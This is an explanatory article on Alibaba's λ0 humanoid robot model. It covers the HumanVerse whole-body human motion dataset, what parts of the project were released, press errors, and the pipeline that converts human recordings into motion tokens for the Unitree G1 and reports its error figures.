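# λ0: Alibaba's humanoid robot model trained on human movement

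## What λ0 is and what Alibaba released

λ0 (lambda-zero) is an AI model for controlling a humanoid robot. Its inputs are a picture from a camera on the robot's head, a written instruction and the current position of the robot's joints. Its output is the next stretch of movement for the body and both hands. Two parts of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, the mapping company Amap and Alibaba Token Hub, introduced the model in October 2026. Xu, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *λ0*, the main paper on the project, report that it completed 25 of 40 trials on a real robot, or 62.5%, across four tasks. The best of the four other models they tried completed 16.

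The project focuses mostly on training data. People wearing a camera and motion trackers recorded 500 hours of everyday activity with no robot present, and the developers converted the recordings into examples for a robot to imitate. They used demonstrations with the robot itself only at the end. Those demonstrations are much slower and more expensive to make than recordings of people, so training a humanoid would be a good deal cheaper if human recordings could replace a large share of them. The project's experiments test how far this is possible.

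### The task, the model and the robot

Roboticists use the term humanoid loco-manipulation for tasks in which a human-shaped robot must coordinate walking or shifting posture with handling objects. In one of the four test tasks in the *λ0* paper, the robot has to approach a bottle on a table, grasp it, lift it clear, get to a bin, press the pedal to open the lid, drop the bottle in, and still be standing on its own three seconds later. The other three tasks are putting a toy in a box with one hand, carrying a box of parts with two, and pushing a chair under a table.

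A robot arm bolted to a workbench is easier to control than a humanoid because its base never moves. When a humanoid leans forward to reach, its weight shifts and it can fall. When it takes a step, its camera and both hands move too, so a hand that was in position to grasp an object no longer is. Engineers therefore cannot easily solve walking and grasping separately and combine them afterwards.

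λ0 belongs to a type called the vision-language-action model, or VLA: a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers commonly build a VLA on top of a model that can already process pictures and text, so that it does not have to learn from scratch what a bottle is. λ0's starting point is Qwen3.5-2B, a small model of about two billion parameters from Alibaba's own Qwen family. λ0 does not drive the motors itself. It passes a compact code for the intended body movement to a separate program, the whole-body controller SONIC, which works out balanced joint movements. Commands for the fingers go straight to the hands.

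The developers also call λ0 a foundation model, a term for a model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. So far this is more an aim than a finding, because they have tested it on only one type of physical robot, a humanoid, and they trained it further on demonstrations from that robot before the main tests.

The robot is the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. It is about 1.3 metres tall, roughly the height of a nine-year-old, and λ0 works with 29 joints in the robot's body. Each arm ends in a Revo 2, a five-fingered hand made by BrainCo that takes six commands. λ0 therefore receives the G1's posture as 41 numbers, plus three that give the direction of gravity relative to the body, which shows how far the robot is leaning. A GoPro HERO13 action camera sits on the robot's head. The people who made the human recordings wore the same camera on a neck mount, which brought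 it down to about the robot's eye level.

The G1 is smaller than a full-sized humanoid, so the results may not generalize to larger robots. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same model, lists the lack of tests on a full-sized humanoid as a limitation.

### Why robot demonstrations cost so much

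A VLA of this kind learns by imitation, so it needs examples that pair each camera image with the action a competent operator took at that moment. The standard way to collect them is teleoperation, in which a person steers a physical robot through a task while a computer records the images and actions.

To collect robot data for λ0, an operator wears a PICO 4 Ultra virtual-reality headset, five body trackers and a pair of motion-sensing gloves. SONIC converts the operator's body movements into control signals for the G1, and a second mapping turns finger movements into commands for the robot's hands. As the robot follows the operator's walking, bending and grasping, its onboard computer records the head camera's footage together with the robot's movements. These data are very good because they come entirely from the robot's own viewpoint and show actions it has already carried out.

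Each teleoperated recording requires a working robot on site. In the *λ0* paper's labour comparison, teleoperation took two people, while recording a human demonstration took one. Someone also has to calibrate the equipment, fix faults, and put the objects back after every attempt. This is tedious but manageable for one task in one laboratory. However, a model trained on examples from only one room may not cope with another, and collecting varied examples is much harder. Recording in a hundred different kitchens would mean taking the robot and its crew to each one.

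The obvious alternative is egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn by the person acting and shows roughly what that person sees. A lot of it already exists; EgoScale, an earlier robot-learning project, used 20,854 hours of human data. It contains no robot actions, but researchers have learned to reconstruct wrist and finger paths from the images and use those as a substitute.

Wrist and finger movements may be enough to train a pair of arms on a fixed stand, but a humanoid also needs data on the legs, hips and back, which a forward-facing head camera mostly misses. Hand positions alone contain little direct information about how a person walked to a table or bent to reach a low shelf. Alibaba therefore recorded body movement with wearable trackers at the same time as the video, creating the HumanVerse dataset.

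### The organisations behind it

Amap runs one of China's main map and navigation services. Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) is an Alibaba business group, according to *Amap met en open source Lambda-0, un modèle humanoïde corps entier* (2026), the French news site Le Fil Robotique's machine-written summary of a story in the Chinese technology outlet Pandaily. Amap's embodied-AI data team and a data technology team at Alibaba helped collect the recordings. The earlier paper also lists affiliations outside Alibaba, with Sichuan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, and its first author, Chongyang Xu, did the work as an intern at Alibaba Token Hub.

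λ0 was not the group's first robot model of the year. Alibaba's Qwen-Robot models date from June 2026. In July Amap presented ABot, which Cao (2026), in *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body*, reported as a five-part framework meant to supply something Amap thought the industry lacked, a complete system that goes on improving a robot's abilities.

A technical paper from the same month bears more directly on λ0. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Amap describe ABot-C0, a motion controller for four-legged robots. They note that large collections of human motion capture had driven much of the recent progress in controlling humanoids, but that this approach is hard to apply to robot dogs, partly because recordings of animal movement are scarcer and harder to make than recordings of people. Mu Xu, one of the two supervisors of the λ0 project, is also an author of the paper.

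### Two papers and a partial release

Alibaba's researchers published two papers on λ0. The first, by Xu and colleagues, came out at the end of September 2026 and calls the dataset HumanVerse-500. The *λ0* paper followed in October and shortens the name to HumanVerse. It adds a more elaborate procedure for fitting human recordings to the robot, and experiments in which the robot attempts tasks that nobody has demonstrated on it.

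The September and October papers report identical scores for λ0, both on the real robot and in simulation, but they differ on how it was made. In the September version, the first stage of training already includes the part of the model that generates actions. In the October version, that part is added only in the second stage. The description of how human motion is converted into robot motion also changed. The October paper neither cites the September one nor explains the differences. It may simply correct and fill out a hasty earlier version, but the papers alone don't show exactly which procedure produced the published scores.

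The λ in the name resembles 人, the Chinese character for "person", and stands for learning from everyday human experience, according to a footnote in the *λ0* paper. Names that combine a Greek letter with a zero are fairly common in this field, and competing models include Ψ0 and ω-0.

Alibaba has made less public than some headlines suggest. In September Xu and colleagues promised to release "our code, models, and data". The October paper links to a project page and to a code repository named openlambda on GitHub, a site for sharing software, but it does not mention a release of the trained model. Two news reports from late October, the French summary and TechNode's *Alibaba’s Amap unveils humanoid model that learns whole-body tasks from human movements* (2026), provide some of the missing details.

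| Item | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code | On GitHub, under the Apache 2.0 licence according to Le Fil Robotique |
| Configuration code for the recording hardware | Released, according to TechNode |
| Sample data | Released, according to TechNode |
| Full 500-hour dataset | Promised in September; neither report lists it as released |
| Trained model weights | Promised in September; neither report lists them as released |

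The last row matters most because nobody outside Alibaba can run λ0 without its weights, the numbers set by training. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software it covers, but it covers only what is in the repository. The two reports leave it unclear how much that is. Le Fil Robotique refers simply to "the code", while TechNode mentions only the code for configuring the recording equipment. Another laboratory could probably use this material to build a similar recording kit and check its files against the samples. It could not repeat the 40 trials with the same model, and it would need a large set of its own recordings to train an equivalent from scratch. On this evidence, Alibaba has opened some of λ0's code, but that is not enough to call λ0 an open model.

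### Errors in the press coverage

Le Fil Robotique wrongly reported in its headline that λ0 had learned only from first-person human data. The last of the three training stages uses demonstrations recorded by teleoperating the G1, and λ0 had been through that stage before it scored 62.5%. The mistake may come from Xu and colleagues' correct statement that the *middle* stage uses only human data. The French article contradicts its own headline further down, where it mentions that the benefit of extra human data appeared with the number of robot demonstrations held constant.

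The same article makes a second, more misleading error. It says λ0 reached 62.5% success on seven tasks with human data alone and no robot demonstrations. That figure is for the four tasks listed earlier, after training on robot demonstrations. A separate test on seven tasks, without robot demonstrations of them, measured task progress, and λ0 averaged 62.2%. Task progress gives points for each completed step, so a robot that picks up an object and then drops it still earns some, and λ0 could have finished far fewer than 62.2% of its attempts. The article probably mixed up the two results because the numbers are nearly the same.

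The *λ0* paper gives a rough estimate of 29 seconds for a human demonstration and 100 for a robot one, which makes human collection 3.4 times faster. These figures average two groups of tasks. The developers put robot collection at 70 seconds and human collection at 33 for one group, and at 130 and 25 for the other. The 70 seconds is about half of two operators' combined labour, not a clocked time. The article makes a smaller error here by treating the overall estimate as a measurement on a single representative task.

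## HumanVerse: recording how people move and handle things

HumanVerse consists of what its developers call whole-body human data, which synchronizes first-person video with the movement of the body and both hands. Each moment in a recording includes a video image and the pose of the legs, back, arms and fingers.

### What other kinds of data leave out

Suppose a person picks up a box from a table, carries it across a room and puts it on a low shelf. A humanoid doing the same has to find the box and the shelf, hold the box securely, walk with it, and get down to shelf height without falling.

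Plain first-person video shows the box and the shelf, and the changing view shows that the person walked over and went down. But it contains no measured positions for the hands or body, and the legs are mostly out of frame. If the view drops by half a metre, the person may have squatted with a straight back or bent over at the hips, which are very different movements for a robot that can fall. In *EgoDex*, a paper from Apple, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) also criticise large video collections such as Ego4D for lacking 3D hand positions and typically not focusing on handling objects.

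Hand-only data adds the paths of the wrists and fingers, so a model can learn how to grip the box, but the data may not show that the person is walking. The tests in the EgoDex paper, for example, express hand positions relative to the camera. Someone carrying a box holds it in roughly the same place in front of them, so their hands barely move relative to a camera they are wearing, and walking ten steps across the room looks much like standing still. Adding the camera's path through the room shows how far they walked, but not how their legs and back moved.

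Studio motion capture has the opposite problem. Performers wear markers or sensors, and the system measures the squat accurately, down to the knees and ankles. The recordings usually lack a matching view of a real box and shelf, so a model can learn how to squat but not what should prompt it to. There is a lot of this data. According to eWeek's *Noitom Releases 617-Hour HiPHI Motion Dataset for Humanoid AI Research* (2026), the motion-capture company Noitom released 617.5 hours of high-precision recordings for free in August 2026, more than all of HumanVerse.

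Teleoperation loses the least, since it records the robot itself, but the robot has to be in the room with the shelf. Robot data can still reach the size of HumanVerse. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), made with Unitree and the AI platform Hugging Face, has more than 500 hours from humanoid robots, on tasks such as organising a kitchen, sweeping a floor and washing clothes. The case for human recordings must therefore rest on what an hour costs and how many different situations it covers.

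### The equipment and the instructions

The person carrying the box wears two separate systems. The neck-mounted GoPro films the scene, while a PICO 4 Ultra headset and small trackers, including some on the wrists, record the body's movements. Software later works out the finger positions from the GoPro footage, so the person doesn't need to wear gloves.

Mounting the camera on the neck makes the human's footage more like the robot's, but the camera points roughly where the chest does. If the wearer glances down at the shelf without leaning, the camera's view doesn't change. A large box held at chest height can also fill much of the frame.

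The *λ0* paper describes a fairly loose protocol in which collectors receive a prompt for an activity and choose the movements themselves. Someone putting a box away picks the route and the grip, decides whether to squat or bend, and may have to adjust the box halfway. The developers keep these corrections in the recording, along with the walk up to the box and the steps in between. That seems sensible because a humanoid has to get into position before it can grasp anything, and a collection of neat final grasps would contain few examples of that.

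The recordings come from homes, shops and supermarkets, offices, industrial sites and outdoor areas. People cook, clean, do laundry, set tables and move large objects. On-the-spot checks flag interruptions, missing data and calibration failures. The developers transcribe the spoken task instructions from the GoPro's audio track and use the text to label each episode, their term for one continuous recording of a task.

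People still have to set out to make these recordings, which may limit how many can be collected. Hoque and colleagues argue that any such method will struggle to match the scale of internet text, which people produce as a by-product of doing something else. They hope that headsets and smart glasses will one day make hand recordings a by-product too. For now the objection also applies to EgoDex, since its collectors recorded it in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Few people seem likely to wear a neck camera, a headset and body trackers for their own reasons.

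The *λ0* paper thanks 16 data collectors by name. If those 16 did all the recording, each wore the equipment for about 31 hours on average, and the dataset reflects the bodies and habits of a small group.

### Putting video, body and hands on one timeline

The GoPro and the PICO system keep separate clocks. If they disagree by a fifth of a second, a person walking at one metre per second is 20 centimetres away from where the picture shows them, and their hands may seem to close before reaching the box. For each episode the developers therefore look for a single time offset, Δ, such that

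t(PICO) = t(GoPro) + Δ

They start with a rough value from the time of capture and refine it using rotation. The GoPro contains a gyroscope, which measures how fast the camera is turning, and the trackers show how fast the body is turning. When the person swings round from the table to the shelf, the same bump appears in both signals, but at different clock times. Software slides one signal along the other and computes how well they match at each offset, a method called cross-correlation. In its basic form, with ω for the speed of rotation, the match is

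C(Δ) = Σ ω(GoPro, t) × ω(body, t + Δ)

summed over all times t in the episode. The best offset is the one that makes C largest. The software then resamples the video and the body movement onto a shared timeline, using only the stretch in which both devices were recording.

One offset per episode is probably enough, because ordinary device clocks drift apart by no more than a few milliseconds in a minute. The method should work less well when someone stands almost still, for example at a sink, because there is little rotation to match. The developers record the synchronization quality of each episode, which would help them find such cases.

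The PICO system supplies the movement of 24 body joints. A program called Dyn-HaMR estimates 21 joints in each hand, namely the wrist and four points on each finger and the thumb. Because the camera moves with the wearer, a hand that drifts left in the picture may be moving left, or the wearer may be turning right. Another program, ViPE, estimates the camera's movement so that Dyn-HaMR can separate the two.

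The developers store each hand's path in two ways. The first is relative to the current camera position, which lets them draw the estimated hand over the picture and see whether it fits. The second is relative to a fixed point, the camera's position in the first usable frame, so it includes the several metres the hands travel as the person carries the box across the room. They store the shape of the fingers separately, relative to the palm and scaled to a standard size, so that large and small hands gripping a box in the same way produce similar numbers.

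Once the person is holding the box, it may hide most of their fingers. The developers leave this gap in the hand data instead of using interpolation, a common fix that draws a smooth path from the last visible pose to the next one. Separate validity masks mark which frames are usable for the body and for the hands, and training ignores the rest. While the box hides the fingers, training can still use the movement of the legs and back.

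This looks like the right choice, because a model can't distinguish an invented pose from an observed one, and the person may have shifted their grip while their fingers were hidden. But fingers often disappear behind an object because they are holding it, so the hand data are likely to be thinnest during grasps, where they would be most useful. The 500 hours are the total before the developers exclude anything, and the *λ0* paper doesn't state how many hours have usable hand data.

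The remaining checks cover timestamps, missing or impossible values, and whether the reconstructed movements fit the video. The developers also divide the data by recording session before cutting it into training examples. Otherwise, a model could train on a recording of someone carrying a box to a shelf and be tested on an almost identical one filmed minutes later. They hold back two test sets of 44 sessions each, with 1,521 episodes in total.

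### What 500 hours amounts to

HumanVerse contains 500 hours of recordings, split into 32,993 episodes that cover 827 types of task. The average episode lasts about 55 seconds, and each type of task has on average about 40 episodes, or 36 minutes of recording. The recordings include 87 million pose frames, each a snapshot of the person's pose, or roughly 48 frames per second.

The average HumanVerse episode lasts 55 seconds, long enough for someone to walk up to a box, carry it somewhere and put it down. EgoDex has 338,000 episodes in 829 hours, an average of about 9 seconds each, which is enough to fold a shirt or unscrew a cap at a table. EgoDex has around 1,700 episodes for each of its 194 tasks, while HumanVerse covers many more tasks with far fewer episodes of each.

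Forty examples are probably too few for a model to learn a difficult task from scratch, and uncommon tasks may well have fewer. If so, the dataset's value would have to come mainly from what the tasks have in common. For example, carrying a box to a shelf and carrying laundry to a machine both involve walking with full hands and then bending down.

### Other collections of human data

The table below compares HumanVerse with six other collections. Most of the details for Nymeria, EgoHumanoid and EgoScale come from the *λ0* paper's survey, which distinguishes data that a project did not report from data it did not collect.

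| Collection | Hours | Body movement | Hand movement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanVerse | 500 | Full body | 21 joints per hand, estimated from video | Recorded; only sample data public in late October 2026 |
| EgoDex | 829 | Upper body | 25 joints per hand, tracked during recording | Released |
| Nymeria | About 300 | Full body | Finger movement not reported | Released |
| EgoHumanoid | Not reported; up to 300 demonstrations | Full body | Full hands | Recorded for the project's own tasks |
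| EgoScale | 20,854 | Not reported | Wrists and hands | Combined from several sources |
| Index | Total not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Exclusive to Figure |
| EgoSuite-Open100K, first release | 10,000 | Full-body share not reported | Hands | Available in August 2026 |
| EgoSuite-Open100K, full plan | 100,000 | Full body in 12,000 hours | Hands | Planned; includes the first release |

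The Nymeria collection had already combined first-person video with full-body movement in 2024, using camera glasses, wristbands and a motion-capture suit to record everyday activities outside the laboratory. HumanVerse adds finger movements and a demonstrated way of turning the recordings into training data for a particular robot.

OpenDriveLab's EgoHumanoid project is closer still, since it also used a PICO headset with trackers to record the full body and hands, and also trained G1. *EgoHumanoid* describes training on plentiful human demonstrations together with a limited amount of robot data. People performed the same tasks that the robot would later attempt. Alibaba's collectors recorded general activities, which is a harder test of whether human experience carries over to a robot, and did so on a larger scale.

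HumanVerse is small next to the hand-only collections such as EgoScale, which is about 40 times larger. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes a November 2026 collection with 50,000 hours of first-person video, 100 times as much as HumanVerse, and detailed annotations of hand movement. First-person hand data is therefore no longer scarce, but synchronized whole-body recordings still seem to be.

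The American robot maker Figure is collecting video on a much larger scale. Figure's *Introducing Index*, from August 2026, reports that people had uploaded more than 16 million videos through its app and that 30 minutes of new video were arriving every second. At that rate, 500 hours arrive in under 17 minutes. These are raw uploads, which Figure then filters for quality, fraud and duplicates, and the announcement gives no total in hours. It mentions written captions for each episode but no body or hand poses. Figure could estimate hand poses from the footage later, as Alibaba does, but recovering the position of legs that were out of frame would be harder.

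Figure counts 373 different tasks per 1,000 hours, while HumanVerse has 827 task types in 500 hours. This does not establish that HumanVerse is more varied, because the two companies may divide activities into tasks differently, and new tasks become rarer as a collection grows.

Judging by its plans, EgoSuite-Open100K, from the company Lightwheel, is the most direct competitor to HumanVerse. Lightwheel's *EgoStandard* lists 80,000 planned hours of head-camera video with hand poses and another 10,000 that add full-body poses. *EgoDemo* lists 8,000 more planned hours with extra cameras on the wrists, and 2,000 with both wrist cameras and full-body poses. Together, these would provide 12,000 hours of full-body data, 24 times as much as HumanVerse. But only 10,000 of the 100,000 hours were available at the August announcement, according to the *λ0* paper, which doesn't specify how many of those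 include full-body data. Users must also apply for access to the wrist-camera data, according to Lightwheel's *EgoPro*.

*HumanPlus-1000* covers the same three streams as HumanVerse, plus the movement of the camera and the 3D layout of the surroundings. Its developers have so far released a preview of 100 sessions. If they and Lightwheel deliver what they have announced, what HumanVerse records will soon no longer be unusual.

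### Limits of the recordings

The hand poses are estimates from a single camera, which captures a hand's position across the picture much more accurately than its distance. Hoque and colleagues warn that hand poses reconstructed from ordinary video can be less accurate without several viewpoints and exact camera positions. For EgoDex, they instead tracked the hands during recording, using the multiple cameras on an Apple Vision Pro headset. Dyn-HaMR is designed for moving cameras, so it should reduce the problem, but the video still won't show a hand that is hidden behind a box.

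An error of two centimetres in hand position may not matter much for lifting a large box with both arms, but it could easily ruin an attempt to pick up a pen. Alibaba's equipment choices suggest that its researchers take this seriously. Their teleoperation gloves capture hand poses reliably even when something hides the hands, according to Xu and colleagues.

The body tracking isn't laboratory-grade either. A headset and a handful of trackers can't measure 24 joints directly, so software infers many of them. The *λ0* paper acknowledges that its body data come from a wearable device rather than optical motion capture, the studio method researchers usually treat as the reference. It doesn't measure the device's error against such a system. The developers' checks would probably catch a knee that bends backwards but miss one that is ten degrees off during a squat.

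The recordings also contain no touch or force data. An empty box and a box full of tools can look the same on video, and the carrier's joints may follow similar paths. The person feels the difference, grips the full box harder, and notices when the shelf has taken the weight and it is safe to let go. A model trained on HumanVerse has to infer all of this from images and poses, which may work well enough for a light cardboard box but much less well for a heavy or fragile load.

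## Converting human recordings into robot training data

A HumanVerse recording pairs a view of a cup with the movement of the person who picked it up. Training λ0 requires the equivalent data for the G1 robot: what its camera would show, how its joints would be positioned, and which command would bring its hand to the cup. Alibaba's developers call this conversion human-to-humanoid alignment, meaning that the recorded images and movements are adjusted to match the robot's camera view and what it can physically do. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

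Retargeting is the part of alignment that converts a human movement into a target movement that a robot with different proportions can perform. The robot's controller won't follow that target exactly, and the picture still shows a human, so alignment also addresses those problems.

### Why copying the movement fails

Suppose a person takes a cup from a kitchen counter. Their hand closes around it 95 centimetres above the floor and 50 centimetres in front of their hips. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAlign*, a companion paper to λ0, use reference heights of 1.55 metres for the human skeleton and 1.25 metres for the G1. (The human figure stops at the head joint, so the person is somewhat taller.) If the robot copied every joint angle, and all its limbs were shorter in the same proportion, each distance would shrink by 1.25/1.55, or about 0.81:

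hand height = 95 × 0.81 ≈ 77 cm

forward reach = 50 × 0.81 ≈ 40 cm

The robot's hand ends up 18 centimetres too low and 10 centimetres short, about 21 centimetres from the cup. If the counter is 90 centimetres high, the hand hits the cupboard below it. A step forward would fix the reach but not the height. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar error on a real G1. Without alignment, its hand came in more than 10 centimetres too low and hit the basket or the table instead of going through the basket's handle.

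Ordinary retargeting does not fix this, even though it takes the robot's proportions into account. Jiang and colleagues gave an established retargeting program, GMR, the correct palm positions and the G1's dimensions. After the controller had carried out the movement in simulation, the right palm was still off by 14.17 centimetres on average, about as much as with no alignment. The error comes from the controller, so a good target movement is not enough.

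### SONIC and motion tokens

SONIC, from the American chip company NVIDIA, is a motion-tracking controller, a neural network trained to make a robot follow a target movement without falling over. It takes no camera images, so it has no information about objects such as cups or counters.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, trained the network by reinforcement learning. A simulated G1 tried to follow a movement, and the network got a higher score the closer the robot stayed to the target pose and speed. The movements came from about 700 hours of studio motion capture. The researchers retargeted them to the G1 and removed those it can't perform, such as climbing stairs, which left 611 hours. Every frame contains a target pose, so the same scoring rule works for walking, dancing and crawling. The simulation also pushed the robot at random and varied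 the floor's friction. The largest training run ran for a week on 128 graphics processors and produced a network of 42 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth the size of λ0.

On a physical G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 test movements, with body parts on average 2.6 centimetres from their targets. That average doesn't show whether the robot could pick up a cup, because the researchers measured the error relative to the robot's own pelvis and against movements they had already converted to the G1's proportions. It therefore leaves out any gap between the robot's hand and the place where the person's hand was. The test for success was also lenient enough to pass the hand that hit the cupboard, since a movement failed only if the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 centimetres too high or too low.

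SONIC has two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a short stretch of upcoming movement into a motion token of 64 numbers, each rounded to one of 32 levels. (Luo and colleagues count this as two tokens of 32 numbers.) Fifty times a second, the decoder combines the token with the robot's last ten readings of its joints, tilt and previous commands, and outputs target angles for all 29 joints. The same token therefore leads to different joint commands if somebody has just bumped into the robot.

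There are separate encoders for human and robot movement. During training, a penalty pushes them to produce the same token for the same movement:

penalty = ‖z(robot) − z(human)‖² + similar terms for a third, mixed input

where z is the token. A person's squat and a G1's squat should therefore get nearly the same code, which is what allows λ0 to learn from both kinds of recording. It also means that SONIC does some retargeting by itself, since a human movement goes in and a robot movement comes out.

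λ0 could predict joint angles directly, but it predicts 50 steps at a time, about a second of movement. Joint angles fixed that far ahead can't respond to a slipping foot. With tokens, λ0 sets the intended movement and SONIC keeps recalculating the joint commands from live sensor readings.

Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that tokens are also easier to learn. They trained one model to predict tokens and another to predict explicit human body poses for SONIC to follow. Across three tasks, the token version succeeded 68% of the time and the pose version 27%. On the hardest task, throwing a can into a pedal bin, the token version succeeded six times out of ten and the pose version never did. The researchers attribute the difference to the tokens being compact, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions predicted 78 and 81 numbers per step. It seems more likely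 that an imperfect token still decodes to a plausible movement, while an imperfect pose may not. The comparison was with body poses rather than joint angles, so it supports λ0's design only indirectly.

The disadvantage of tokens is that they tie the data to one controller. If Alibaba switched to a different controller or robot, it would have to convert HumanVerse again.

### Correcting the movement before training

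The most direct way to fix a misplaced hand would be to override SONIC's arm commands while the robot moves. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) tested three versions of this in simulation, and all 60 runs were unstable. The paper is from a joint project of OpenDriveLab and Alibaba that builds on EgoHumanoid. In one version, the hands were within 2.5 centimetres of their targets on average, but the robot was visibly unsteady. Moving an arm shifts the robot's weight, so the commands SONIC has computed for the rest of the body no longer fit.

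λ0's developers instead change what goes into SONIC, and they do it offline, before any training. SONIC still produces all the joint commands, so it can keep the body coordinated.

They begin with a target for each hand. In Chen and colleagues' version, the target keeps the palm's orientation and its horizontal distance from the hips. Its height takes account of the robot's shorter legs:

target above robot's hips = palm above person's hips + person's hip height − robot's hip height

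If a cup is 5 centimetres above a person's hips, and the hips are 90 centimetres above the floor, the cup is 95 centimetres above the floor. For a robot with hips at 75 centimetres, the cup's target is therefore 20 centimetres above the robot's hips.

The targets then stay fixed through every later correction, because the corrections don't move the cup in the picture. If the developers moved a target to wherever the G1 reaches comfortably, λ0 would learn from examples in which the cup is in one place and the hand closes in another. With fixed targets, a smaller robot has to reach the full 50 centimetres in front of its hips, and may have to lean to do it.

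To correct the human reference, the developers shrink a copy of the human skeleton to the G1's height and adjust its pose until its hands are on the targets. In the cup example, this mostly means raising the arm. They then apply the same angle changes to the original human movement and run the result through SONIC.

Jiang and colleagues describe a close relative of this step in more detail. Their software changes only the collar, shoulder and elbow joints, and looks for the changes that minimise

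L = hand error + size of the changes + jerkiness of the changes

with a weight on each term. The last two terms prevent the software from fixing the hand by twisting the arm into a strange position or making it twitch. Legs and walking path stay as recorded. In their basket task, this reduced the palm error from 14.27 to 6.48 centimetres.

This removes much of the error from the difference in height, but it can't remove the error from the difference in build, because a human body scaled down to 1.25 metres still has different joints from the robot's, in different places.

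**Correcting the robot reference.** The next correction uses a model of the G1's actual joints and a method called inverse kinematics. Ordinary, or forward, kinematics starts from the joint angles and calculates where the hand is. Inverse kinematics starts from where the hand should be and finds joint angles that put it there. For a simple arm with two 20-centimetre segments, a wrist 30 centimetres from the shoulder needs an elbow angle θ such that

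30² = 20² + 20² − 2 × 20 × 20 × cos θ

which gives about 97 degrees. A G1 has many more joints between its hips and its hand, so there are usually endless solutions. The software looks for one that stays close to the original movement and changes smoothly over time. For tasks done with the hands, Chen and colleagues let it adjust only the arms and waist. SONIC's robot encoder then turns the corrected movement into tokens.

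This step makes the biggest difference. Across 50 tasks, it cut Chen and colleagues' average hand error from 17.03 to 5.22 centimetres, but repeating it eight times only reduced the error to 5.01. By then the target movement is about as good as geometry can make it. Inverse kinematics accounts for lengths and angles but not weight, force or delay, so it can't correct an arm that lags behind its command or a torso that shifts to keep the robot balanced.

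**Adjusting the motion tokens.** The last correction deals with these errors of execution. The software runs the tokens through SONIC in a physics simulator, which roboticists call a rollout, and measures how far each hand ends up from its target. If a hand is 5 centimetres low, the software looks for small changes to the 64 numbers that would raise it by 5 centimetres. It minimises

‖predicted change in hand pose − remaining error‖²

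plus penalties for large or abrupt changes. The prediction comes from SONIC's decoder, the geometry of the robot, and a small network trained to estimate how the simulated robot responds to altered commands. A gradient shows how the result changes when each number in the token goes up or down slightly. The software follows it for 400 small steps, runs a new rollout, measures what is left, and starts again. Chen and colleagues use eight rounds.

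After inverse kinematics, eight rounds of adjustment reduced the average error to 4.10 centimetres. Without inverse kinematics first, the error was still 14.16 centimetres after eight rounds, probably because each round can make only small changes. Replacing the trained response network with the assumption that the hand moves exactly as commanded gave an error of 4.25 centimetres, so most of the benefit seems to come from repeatedly checking the result in simulation.

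Jiang and colleagues get a similar effect more simply, by shifting the target to offset the error. If the palm comes out 6 centimetres too low, their software raises the target by 65% of that, about 4 centimetres, and solves for the pose again. Two rounds reduced the error on the basket task from 6.48 to 1.65 centimetres.

Neither method can remove errors that don't occur in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues' simulation has a floor but no objects. The only substitute for an object is a downward force equal to the weight of an empty 200-gram basket. A full toolbox would pull a real robot's arms down much harder.

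### What ends up in the dataset

For each recording, λ0's developers keep the best valid result from the three corrections. If none improves on the original, they fall back on the original human movement, run through SONIC without alignment. Chen and colleagues also allow the uncorrected version, but only if it passes their checks: at most 5 centimetres and 15 degrees of hand error, and limits on how far the robot sinks or tilts. They discard a recording if no version passes. The *λ0* paper doesn't report the limits for HumanVerse or how many recordings needed the fallback. These omissions matter because an unaligned movement can easily be 17 centimetres off.

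The chosen rollout also supplies the state of the robot's joints just before each command, which no human recording contains. λ0 receives this state as an input, so it has to be realistic. SONIC's decoder also needs a record of recent states. When Jiang and colleagues left that record blank while creating their data, the resulting model did not reach the basket in any of 20 trials.

Software converts finger movements separately and more crudely. It reduces the 21 estimated joints of each human hand to the six commands that the Revo 2 hand accepts, so much of the detail of a grip is lost.

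The conversion takes a lot of computing, but people don't have to stand next to a robot while it runs. Chen and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds per frame for one round of inverse kinematics and eight of token adjustment. At that rate, HumanVerse's 87 million frames would take 36,000 hours. Each of their workstations handled three recordings at a time, so 50 workstations could finish in about ten days.

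### Is an error of 3.8 centimetres small enough?

The main accuracy check covers 50 tasks and 112 recordings, about an hour of data. It tests the inverse kinematics and the token adjustment, but not the correction of the human reference. The table also shows Chen and colleagues' results for closing a laptop, a task they later tried on the real robot.

| Stage | 50 tasks: position | 50 tasks: orientation | Laptop: position | Laptop: orientation |
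|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement run through SONIC | 17.03 cm | 36.06° | 14.08 cm | 29.43° |
| After inverse kinematics | 5.22 cm | 21.81° | 4.22 cm | 13.84° |
| After token adjustment, best version | 3.83 cm | 10.85° | 3.04 cm | 9.50° |

The position error fell by 78% and the orientation error by 70%, but both figures come from simulation and from about 1/500 as much data as HumanVerse contains. The errors are measured against the recorded hand position, so they don't include any error in the original tracking.

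An error of 3.8 centimetres is probably too large for a robot that has to grasp a cup on the first try. If the error is spread evenly over three directions, it is about 2.2 centimetres in each. A hand that opens to 11 centimetres has 1.5 centimetres to spare on either side of an 8-centimetre-wide cup, so an average sideways error would knock it. An 11-degree tilt would also shift the fingertips by nearly 2 centimetres if they are 10 centimetres from the centre of the palm.

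A large box requires less precise hand placement. If the robot presses its palms against the sides, they can be 2 centimetres too high or too far forward with little effect. But the distance between the hands matters, because palms that are each 2 centimetres too far out don't touch the box.

A laptop lid is easier still, since the hand can press almost anywhere along its front edge. In Chen and colleagues' real-robot tests, the laptop score was zero with unaligned data, 47% with an error of 4.22 centimetres and 53% with an error of 3.04 centimetres, so removing the first 10 centimetres of error helped far more than removing the last one.

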